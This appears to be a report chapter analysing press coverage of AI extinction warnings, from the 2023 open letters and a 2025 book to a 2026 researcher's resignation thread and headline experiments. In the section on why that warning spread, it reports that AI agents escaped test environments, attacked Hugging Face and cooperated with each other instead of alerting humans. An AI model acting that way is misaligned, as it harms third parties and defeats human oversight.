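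The figures also give some support to critics who hold the distraction hypothesis, since existential risk received almost four times as much attention as AI's effect on the environment. But articles about societal harm outnumbered those about existential risk by seven to one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings of extinction have pushed present harms out of the news. The counts do not measure how much coverage present harms would have received if nobody had warned of extinction.

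A count also gives every article the same weight, so Ian Hogarth's widely read essay on "God-like AI" would count as much as a phone review with one relevant paragraph near the end. None of these studies measures how many people saw an article, how widely they shared it on social media, or what they believed afterwards. A few extinction stories could reach more people than hundreds of reports on privacy law. A count of newspaper articles would also leave out Coxon's original warning, which was a social media post.

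The most serious limit on using these figures today is the dates they cover. The newspaper samples with published shares for existential risk end in October 2024, and CARMA's ends in June 2026. In September 2026, Axios described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. None of the samples covers that month, when the subject may well have dominated newspaper coverage.

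## How the 2023 open letters and a 2025 bestseller were received

There are enough documents about the open letters of spring 2023 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book of September 2025 to follow closely how reporters and critics treated each warning. Averages over thousands of articles hide this detail.

### The British press before the letters

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. She used the roughly 200 from British newspapers to trace who had been warning whom.

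The earliest article, from 2007, is an excited *Daily Telegraph* piece about a television series in which the physicist Michio Kaku promised that humanity would master nature. In 2012 Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Two years later Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, to argue in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bostrom compared people to small children playing with a bomb. Nerlich found what seemed to be a lone dissenter, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who pointed out in 2015 that a program, like the Ebola virus, needs no intelligence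 to wreak havoc at scale.

British readers had therefore seen the film and nuclear comparisons long before ChatGPT, mostly from the same few men. Nerlich's numbers are less informative than her examples because her search would have missed an article that said AI might "wipe out humanity" without using the academic phrase. Part of the rise may therefore reflect wider use of that phrase.

### The pause letter

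The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out in late March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

The letter does not use the word "extinction". It comes closest in a series of four questions. The first two are about propaganda and lost jobs, the third is whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last is whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Most of the practical requests are routine: new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The signatories stressed that they did not want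 to stop AI development in general. They cited human cloning and other technologies that society had already put on hold as precedents.

The institute's list of prominent signatories began with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun. Musk was fourth. Marcus, Price, Tallinn, Soares and several DeepMind researchers also signed. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

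Some early signatures on the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter were fake. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published within days of the letter, the institute explained that someone had shared the letter before its release and that people had maliciously added false names. It said it had since checked the names at the top of the list, and conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with the institute.

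The impression the letter gave depended a good deal on which signatory was named first. Fortune (2023) led with Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and its headline called the proposed pause a "6-month ban". *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Bengio's own Montreal institute, Mila, called the letter a plea for safer AI. The introduction to a 2026 podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, says that more than 30,000 "experts" signed. That overstates the signatories' expertise, since even the letter's own selection of prominent signatories included a children's author and a former presidential candidate.

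The sharpest reply came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The first source listed for its opening claim, that advanced AI poses profound risks, is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. On 31 March those researchers published a statement agreeing with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarking, which they said they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these requests, and that the letter ignored harm already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

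That is a little unfair to the letter, which does begin with propaganda and jobs. The complaint is stronger against the letter's main proposal, a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have left GPT-4 and weaker systems on sale, so it would not have helped anyone they were already hurting. The letter also called for watermarks and liability rules, which might have helped, but few people remember it for them.

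Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, so he declined to sign it, although his future co-author had signed. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

### One sentence and its headlines

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety avoided most of these quarrels by asking people to sign a single sentence that contained no proposal: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The 22-word statement gives no probability or date, and doesn't specify who should do the mitigating.

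The statement was deliberately short. A brief preamble said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The organisers' announcement on an online forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, said they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window. They also verified signatories by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names.

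According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading labs (Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind). Leaders from Meta had not signed. The release also called it crucial to address present harms, which the statement did not mention.

Its headline, though, described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had listed AI as a priority beside nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the two are equally likely or equally deadly, so the first exaggeration came from the organisers. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* repeated it. The title of AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning: Treat AI Risks as Global Priority* (2023) kept the request but dropped the reason for it, although the article raised the existential threat in its first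 line. In the business magazine *Entrepreneur*, Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) added the word "terrifying" and followed the quotation with "Yikes."

| Text | Danger | Global priority? | Nuclear war | Who is warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | Extinction | Yes | Another priority | Scientists, executives and others |
| Press release headline | Extinction | No | A risk on the same scale | Top AI scientists |
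| Engadget | Extinction | No | A risk on a par | Industry leaders |
| DW | Extinction | No | Absent | Top AI executives |
| AIwire | "AI risks" | Yes | Absent | AI researchers |
| Bova | "Threat to humanity" | No | Absent | Global tech leaders |

The last column probably mattered as much as the others. Readers who learn that scientists are worried may think of a laboratory finding, but if they learn that executives are worried, they may wonder whether the warning is meant to sell something. Both descriptions were accurate, since the list contained hundreds of people of both kinds. But a headline about executives makes it easier to argue that the warning is marketing, and *Nature*'s editorial made a version of that argument a few weeks later.

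Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who signed the statement, objected to the coverage. He wrote on 1 June that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He put the danger in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had taken the statement to mean that. The sentence he signed included the words "risk of extinction", so the headline writers were hardly at fault. But his case shows that the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people believe AI could cause human extinction. Rees made a similar distinction in *The Independent* on 4 June, calling AI a pandemic-scale threat but denying that it would bring the death of humanity.

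By then, Nerlich writes, the subject had become a major talking point. She describes a cartoon of two men in a pub. One has heard that AI could kill humans within two years and is relieved that he can stop worrying about climate change. The latest British article in her sample was about the AI summit that the UK would host that autumn.

### The book and its sales

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will have goals that nobody chose and will kill everyone in pursuing them. It therefore calls on governments to halt the development of such systems everywhere and to be ready to enforce the halt with military strikes.

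*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well for a book on this subject. It entered the *New York Times* list at number eight on 5 October, according to a copy in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). A forum post titled *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* puts it seventh on the newspaper's combined print and electronic nonfiction list. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported early ranks of eighth in nonfiction on Apple Books and second in the UK.

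Yet the book is missing from the hardcover nonfiction top ten that *Publishers Weekly* (2025) printed for the book's first week on sale. The two lists are compatible because *Publishers Weekly* counts cookbooks and self-help with other nonfiction, while *The New York Times* ranks them separately. Five of the ten *Publishers Weekly* titles were cookbooks or self-help, so the book probably ranked around thirteenth by that count. None of these lists includes the number of copies it sold.

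Interviews may have reached more people than the book did. The writers' Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) said in a fundraising appeal that millions had viewed appearances by one or both of them. The institute had an incentive to overstate the figure, but it is plausible for a publicity tour. Apart from a survey at a Harvard event about the book, there is little evidence of how the book or the interviews affected people's opinions.

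### Reviewers on the argument

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* starts from the position that when a book claims everyone is about to die, all that matters is whether it is correct. Several reviewers addressed that question and reached quite different answers.

Marcus wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things are worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". He found the book thoughtful and entertaining but deeply flawed, and advised reading it very skeptically. In his newsletter, he placed the truth somewhere between the Scientology comparison in *The New York Times* and Tegmark's view that it was the most important book of the decade. Marcus and Tegmark disagreed about the book even though both had signed the pause letter two years earlier.

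Jacob Aron wrote in *New Scientist* that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was "fatally flawed" and that the effort would be better spent on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. Adam Becker complained in *The Atlantic* that the book had no evidence-based scientific case, only "flat assertions and shaky analogies", a line quoted on the book's Book Marks page. Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that his instinct was that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but he could not be certain they were wrong.

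Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times* of London, was among the favourable reviewers. He found the claims credible and hoped they were mistaken. In an interview in the American edition of *The Spectator*, Soares guessed that a child born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to graduate from high school. Paul Wood wrote in the same magazine that the book was important and that people should consider its arguments while they still could.

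In *The end is nigh*, published in The Spectator's British edition, James Ball called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and weak technical analysis, with the worst geopolitical assessment anyone was likely to read that year. He objected mainly to the book's remedy. Bombing countries that do forbidden AI research, he argued, could easily start a nuclear war that would itself wipe out humanity. He doubted that China would do nothing while the United States attacked North Korea over a data centre. This objection is more useful than most because even someone who accepts everything the book says about superintelligence still has to answer it. Yudkowsky had been vulnerable to it since his *Time* essay.

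A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, divides the book at a similar point. The writer considers the first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience, but the last part bad enough to skip. The book did not persuade the writer of its thesis because it leaves counterarguments the writer thinks crucial unanswered. The writer still recommends it to lay readers.

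### Reviewers on the prose

The most quoted review of the book is Stephen Marche's in *The New York Times*. He wrote that the book read like a Scientology manual, broken up by unhelpful parables, and that following its tangents was like being shut in a room with "the most annoying students you met in college" while they tried mushrooms. Grace Byron, in *The Washington Post*, also disliked the parables, whose characters include alien birds debating how many stones belong in a nest. In the extract that the Las Vegas Review-Journal published as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, she says the parables sometimes read like gibberish.

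Reviewers' opinions of the writing did not track their opinions of the argument. Aron rejected the argument but found the book extremely readable. Ian Leslie of *The Observer* was also unconvinced but thought it "a lot of fun". Whipple, who was convinced, compared it to a thriller. *Book Review*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the book should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". Clara Collier, in Asterisk, found it more accessible and slightly less condescending than the pair's earlier work, but much less coherent. Her complaint is partly about the argument, since a premise that the text never properly explains is a problem however pleasant the sentences are.

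### Reviewers on the authors

Much of the coverage was about Yudkowsky himself. Kevin Roose profiled him in *The New York Times* as "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". The *New Statesman* titled its hostile piece "The guru of the AI apocalypse". Byron wrote that the book often read like a missive from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

Friendly writers did this too. Alexander's *Book Review* describes MIRI as a loosely organised group of weird people, one of whom cannot be talked out of wearing a sparkly top hat in public. When he was giving out grants for AI safety, he asked why he should fund them rather than better connected groups, and they answered "moral clarity". He says most people in the field, including him, are uncertain and confused. Before publication, the computer scientist Aaronson praised the pair's foresight in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone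 Dies*. He wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had, so the least he could do was change his view, and that his readers should too. Like the label "doomsday preacher", this argument relies on the pair's record, and its strength depends on how good that record is.

Some remarks about the men do bear on the claim. Kraus's review in Lawfare recalls that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" in 2022 because he thought survival was unattainable, and observes that his pessimism has not changed while AI has changed a great deal. Collier also thinks both men are persistently unable to update their beliefs. If so, their confidence is poor evidence of danger. According to the critic Émile P. Torres, as reported in Arc, Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence would eventually be desirable, perhaps built by re-engineered descendants of humanity, and play this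 down in the book to win allies for a halt. Readers may well want to know this before joining them, but leaving it out would not make the danger any smaller.

### Complaints that came back

The complaint that Bender and Gebru made in 2023 came up again in 2025. In a passage included in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), Byron lists reasons to oppose AI that the book passes over, among them "job loss, economic decline, environmental degradation and racism". The Las Vegas newspaper's shortened version omits that passage but keeps the reference to aggrieved patriarchs. Marche reviewed the book in *The New York Times* together with *The AI Con*, by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, so readers saw the two camps side by side. A milder form of the complaint is that people already have enough to worry about. In his article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lawson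 (2025), a medical journal editor, discusses the state of the health service, two wars and the climate before he gets to the book, and is almost embarrassed to repeat its "melodramatic" message.

The warnings were again compared to films and religions, with tabloids invoking Terminator and Marche a Scientology manual. A more moderate view also recurred, held by Schneier and Rees in 2023 and by Marcus and Levy in 2025, that the danger is real or at least possible but those warning most loudly go too far. This view gets less attention than the extremes, perhaps because it makes a dull headline.

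The marketing argument suited a statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, but it is awkward to use against a book by two men who want to close those companies down. Becker, one of the book's harshest critics, said they were earnest and "not grifters", but he thought they were wrong.

These patterns are easy to overstate. Some of the same people took part in both debates, so some of the repetition is the same disagreement between the same people. The book's apparent reception also depends on which reviews are chosen. The three that Book Marks collected, from *The New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and *The Washington Post*, are all hostile or cool, and anyone who read only those would conclude that critics had panned the book. The magazines that booksellers and librarians use to choose stock give the opposite impression. *Kirkus Reviews* called it "a timely and terrifying education",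 and *Booklist* gave it a starred review and called it a fire alarm. To learn which reaction was more common, someone would have to collect all the reviews by a fixed rule and code them, as the content analysts did with the news.

The same difficulty affects claims about whether the public was still paying attention. MIRI told its donors at the end of 2025 that rogue superintelligence was increasingly part of public discussion. The podcast that mentioned 30,000 experts said that after 2023 "we moved on", to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Both claims are impressions, and the newspaper samples that could have tested them end in October 2024.

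## The resignation of September 2026

Public interest in the subject may have faded after 2023, but it returned on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher little known outside the labs, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X (formerly Twitter). He had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic.

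### The thread and the replies

Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive on the story, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes. According to The Daily Wire, the article went online just before 8 p.m. in New York, and Coxon posted his thread within 20 minutes. It was already 9 September in London, which may be why Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) give that date in *AISN #81*. In the *Journal*, Amrith Ramkumar quoted Coxon as finding it "kind of insane" that such work happens on laptops in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project.

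The environmental journalist Revkin (2026) reproduced all seven parts of the thread the same evening in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wrote that people in the industry "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". By his account, many at OpenAI carried on because they had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that the American labs could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

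Coxon gave no probability, didn't explain how AI would kill anyone, and never used the word "extinction". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied at 9:27 p.m. in New York, less than an hour and a half after the thread. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Marcus reproduced the reply on 10 September, when it had 37.2 million views.

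Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, backed Coxon in his own thread. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at the company, agreed with Coxon's account. Two days before these events, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured binding rules to slow it down.

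These replies are good evidence of what some of Coxon's colleagues believe, but they don't show how many others agree. Coxon wrote as if everyone who builds AI shared the fear. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that a substantial group at the labs holds similar views but isn't sure they are a majority. Marks's remark about seniority would be easy to check with an anonymous staff survey.

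On 9 September Coxon gave interviews to Axios and *Time*, and he soon spoke to *Wired* too. Bret Baier questioned him on Fox News, and Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN. PBS News Hour opened with the story that evening and interviewed Ramkumar. By then Coxon had a Wikipedia article.

### How many people saw it

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's thread had over 115 million views on 9 September, and The Daily Wire found more than 150 million about a day later. Lichtenberg compares the thread with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Even 100 million views would be over 16 times Leike's count and about 100 times Sharma's. Hubinger's reply had about six times as many views as Leike's post.

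One user can see the same post several times, so a post can have more views than viewers. Several journalists overlooked this. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) writes that the posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg at one point refers to "over 100 million accounts". The Daily Wire went further and claimed that tens of millions more people were seeing the thread every hour. At that rate, the thread would have passed 150 million views early on the first morning. The average over the first two days was nearer three or four million views an hour.

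The gap in reach between Coxon and the others is far too large for double counting to explain, but the three men did not send the same message. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is a complaint about safety culture at one company. Sharma's letter was vaguer. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* calls it "cryptic" and reports that he worried about a series of connected crises, including bioterrorism. Neither man wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Some of the gap may therefore come from what Coxon wrote rather than when he wrote it.

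### What the coverage made of the warning

Many early reports treated the warning as a safety alarm from people in a position to know. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) noted the critics' charge of hype, but said its reporters had talked to dozens of people at the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". Axios argued that it would be reckless not to take these people seriously, since they see models before the public does. *Time* ran an interview by Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, whose headline continued "Now He's Afraid It Could Kill Us". The Associated Press was more careful than most and wrote that "some" people working on AI believed it could threaten human life.

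Other journalists tried to explain what researchers mean by such numbers. Axios's article on p(doom) describes a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control. Readers could tell from this comparison that such estimates were neither new nor confined to Anthropic.

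In a follow-up, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might come from recursive self-improvement. Coverage often omitted this qualification. Nolan's report and Axios' p(doom) article both left it out, though the Daily Wire, which attacked him and Coxon at length, printed it. Someone who heard only "more than 10%" could easily have thought he meant the risk from current chatbots.

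### Attacks on Coxon

Gizmodo mocked Coxon as a "Doomlord" and suggested his best line needed a campfire and a flashlight held under the chin, but it also made the fair point that he had revealed no secrets. The Daily Wire's attacks on his character were more serious. It called the resignation "an op" and Coxon an entry-level employee without an impressive technical background. It also called him a political operative, because a blogger had found his photograph on the website of Newspeak, a British organisation that had tried to influence politics.

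Marcus disagrees with Coxon about extinction but defended him against claims about his background. He wrote that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and that a thread casting him as a Democratic operative had no real evidence. He thought it was absurd to call someone "entry-level" who had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A photograph on a website may show a past connection, but it is not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else sent him to resign.

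It is fairer to question his financial interests. Anthropic staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon told Axios that he left two months too early. Fortune (2026) argued that this protects him from the charge that he stands to make millions. That is true of Anthropic, but he still has shares in OpenAI, so he could gain a little if fear raised the value of AI companies. However, profit seems an unlikely motive, since he was accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and proposing a ban that would hurt its business.

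### Criticism of the journalists

Marcus's main complaint about the coverage is that journalists rarely separated what Coxon could testify to from what he could not. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he was a good witness to what people there think, but he had no special knowledge of how a machine could kill eight billion people, the part that worried Anderson Cooper.

Two writers blamed the press more broadly. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign against AI, wrote that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused them of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Coxon had claimed neither. He wrote nothing about awareness in his thread, and the dangerous systems he described were ones he expected to arrive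 soon. If reporters made those claims, the claims were their own, and Bode would need to name the reports.

Jones has a stronger case, but at least one broadcaster did ask. In an NPR interview published by the Oregon station KLCC (2026), the host called the claim "jaw-dropping" and asked how it could happen. The reporter's answer began with Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecast is a reasonable source for a scenario, but Kokotajlo is another worried former lab employee, so it is not independent evidence. Even so, as Linehan (2026) wrote in the *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, readers were left "uncomfortably short on answers".

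Lambert objects for a different reason. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that attacks on power grids or with biological weapons do deserve discussion. In his view, people grouped all of these under "existential risk" and left little room for those who take AI's dangers seriously but don't expect it to kill everyone. He predicted that accelerationists would use the panic as an excuse to dismiss safety work altogether. Lambert has a stake in this because he supports open models, which anyone can download, and fears that a frightened government would restrict them. But his worry that moderate views get little room fits how critics treated those views in 2023 and 2025.

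### Why this warning and not the others

Coxon himself explained it to *Wired* as "basically a question of timing". That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. NPR's reporter cited people who were struck that the agents seemed more inclined to work with each other than to alert a human. Lambert thinks the hacks and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had made people readier to respond to a warning, and Coxon's happened to come next. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground.

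Lichtenberg stresses a different change, which had little to do with superintelligence. Americans had become angry about data centres, the huge buildings of computers that AI runs on. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. In February and March 2026, three opinion trackers found that an even three-way split had turned into majority opposition. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Axios adds that Americans were souring on AI over jobs. People who already disliked the industry may have been readier to believe the worst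 about it.

This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that the anger came first. Coxon did not mention data centres, power bills or jobs, and someone who objects to a noisy data centre nearby may not care about superintelligence. Better evidence would be a finding that people who opposed data centres were more likely to share or believe the thread than people with similar politics who didn't mind data centres.

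Coxon's warning also stood out because people still working at Anthropic backed it. Critics can dismiss someone who quits as a disgruntled former employee, but that is harder when the company's head of alignment science agrees in public and keeps his job. Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger replied. His reply also included a number, which fits easily into a headline. However, the thread may already have been spreading fast when he replied. X has hourly view counts that would help settle this.

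Organised promotion may have helped the thread spread at first. The Daily Wire cites a researcher, Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three groups that want more caution about AI had reposted it within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their sister organisations, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon told Baier that he had not coordinated his resignation with any third party. Lambert suspects that Coxon had told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert considers normal practice. He also notes that Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. But he doesn't think anyone, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would spread. Advocates can help a post get attention in its first hour, but if they could produce 150 million views at will, they would presumably have done it before.

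Comparing Coxon's thread with earlier warnings gives a rough check on these explanations. The table includes the July 2026 letter in which lab employees asked the US government for ways to slow AI down.

| Warning | Public backing from current lab staff | Most Americans against data centres | Models had recently escaped tests | Said AI could kill everyone | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Little | No | No | No | 6.1 million |
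| Sharma, February 2026 | Little | Just turning | No | No | About 1 million |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Over 1,100 signatures | Yes | Yes | No | No count |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Hubinger, Marks, Benton | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 150 million |

The July letter is the most useful comparison. More than a thousand insiders signed it, after OpenAI's models had escaped and opinion had turned against data centres, yet it caused nothing like the September panic. Insider support, the escape and hostility to data centres were therefore not enough, even together. Coxon added a blunt statement that people could die, a date, and a single person with a story to tell on television. Bluntness alone was probably not enough either, since the one-sentence statement of 2023 mentioned extinction plainly and no comparable panic followed.

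### How a cascade works

Lichtenberg also offers what he calls "a less comfortable explanation", the availability cascade that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone makes a vivid claim in public.
2. People often judge how likely a thing is by how easily it comes to mind, so those who have just heard the claim find it more plausible.
3. Some of them repeat it because they believe it. Others join in because they don't want to look ignorant or uncaring.
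4. Reporters and politicians see how many people are talking about the claim, and start talking about it too.
5. More people hear it, from what look like separate sources, and the process returns to step 2.

None of these steps depends on whether the claim is true.

In September, reporters covered the thread's view count as news, and each report brought the thread more readers. Politicians in both American parties responded within about two days, which gave reporters another story. Someone who saw the claim on X, on CNN and in a senator's statement might have thought that three sources had confirmed it, when all three were repeating one thread.

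A simpler relative, the information cascade, shows why a crowd can be poor evidence even when everybody in it is sensible. Take an invented case in which a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hunch that is right two times in three. They give their verdicts aloud, one after another. If the first two agree, the third should go along with them even if her own hunch points the other way, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two people start afresh. Two people in a row are

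both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9,

both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

A crowd that agrees is therefore right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for one person with a hunch. Even in a crowd of a million, everyone after the first two people adds nothing to its accuracy.

Hubinger and Marks knew the colleagues whose beliefs they described, so they were not simply following a crowd. Their evidence about those beliefs was partly independent of Coxon's. Most of the people who repeated the claim afterwards did not know those colleagues.

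The cascade explanation is hard to test on a single case because almost any small accident could start a cascade, such as which accounts shared a post first or how X's software ranked it that evening. The explanation would have fitted equally well if Sharma's letter had spread widely and Coxon's thread had not. View counts also don't measure whether repetition changed anyone's mind, since they include people who shared the thread to laugh at it. A proper test would need to follow the same people over several days and record how often they heard the claim and how plausible they found it.

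A cascade is compatible with the other explanations. Lichtenberg points out that one starts more easily when the audience is already angry. The July letter and the two earlier resignations rule out the idea that anger over data centres, or an insider's resignation, produces this kind of attention by itself. They can't show how much each condition contributed in September, when all were present at once.

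## Experiments on what the warnings do to audiences

Experiments can show some of a warning's effects on the people who see it. Researchers give one group a warning to read, give another group a different text or nothing, and ask both the same questions. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the text.

### The distraction hypothesis

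In the summer and autumn of 2023, many critics answered the open letters with the distraction hypothesis, the claim that extinction warnings draw attention or resources away from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said a "ghost story" was diverting attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". AI company executives, including Nick Clegg of Meta and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, also used the argument, though they had commercial reasons to dislike talk of extinction as well.

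Blake Richards and his colleagues were among the few of these critics who explained how the distraction would happen. In the same essay where they argued that a superintelligence would need people, they wrote that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is true, but a story about one danger of AI could still make readers more alert to its other dangers, or it could take their attention from something unrelated to AI.

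The hypothesis also combines several claims that could be true or false separately:

- people who hear about extinction become less concerned about present harms;
- editors give present harms less space;
- donors give less money to people who work on them;
- legislators spend less time on them.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

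One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content and not in tone or politics.

Participants then rated harms and benefits in up to three ways: how capable AI is of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically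 significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
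| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
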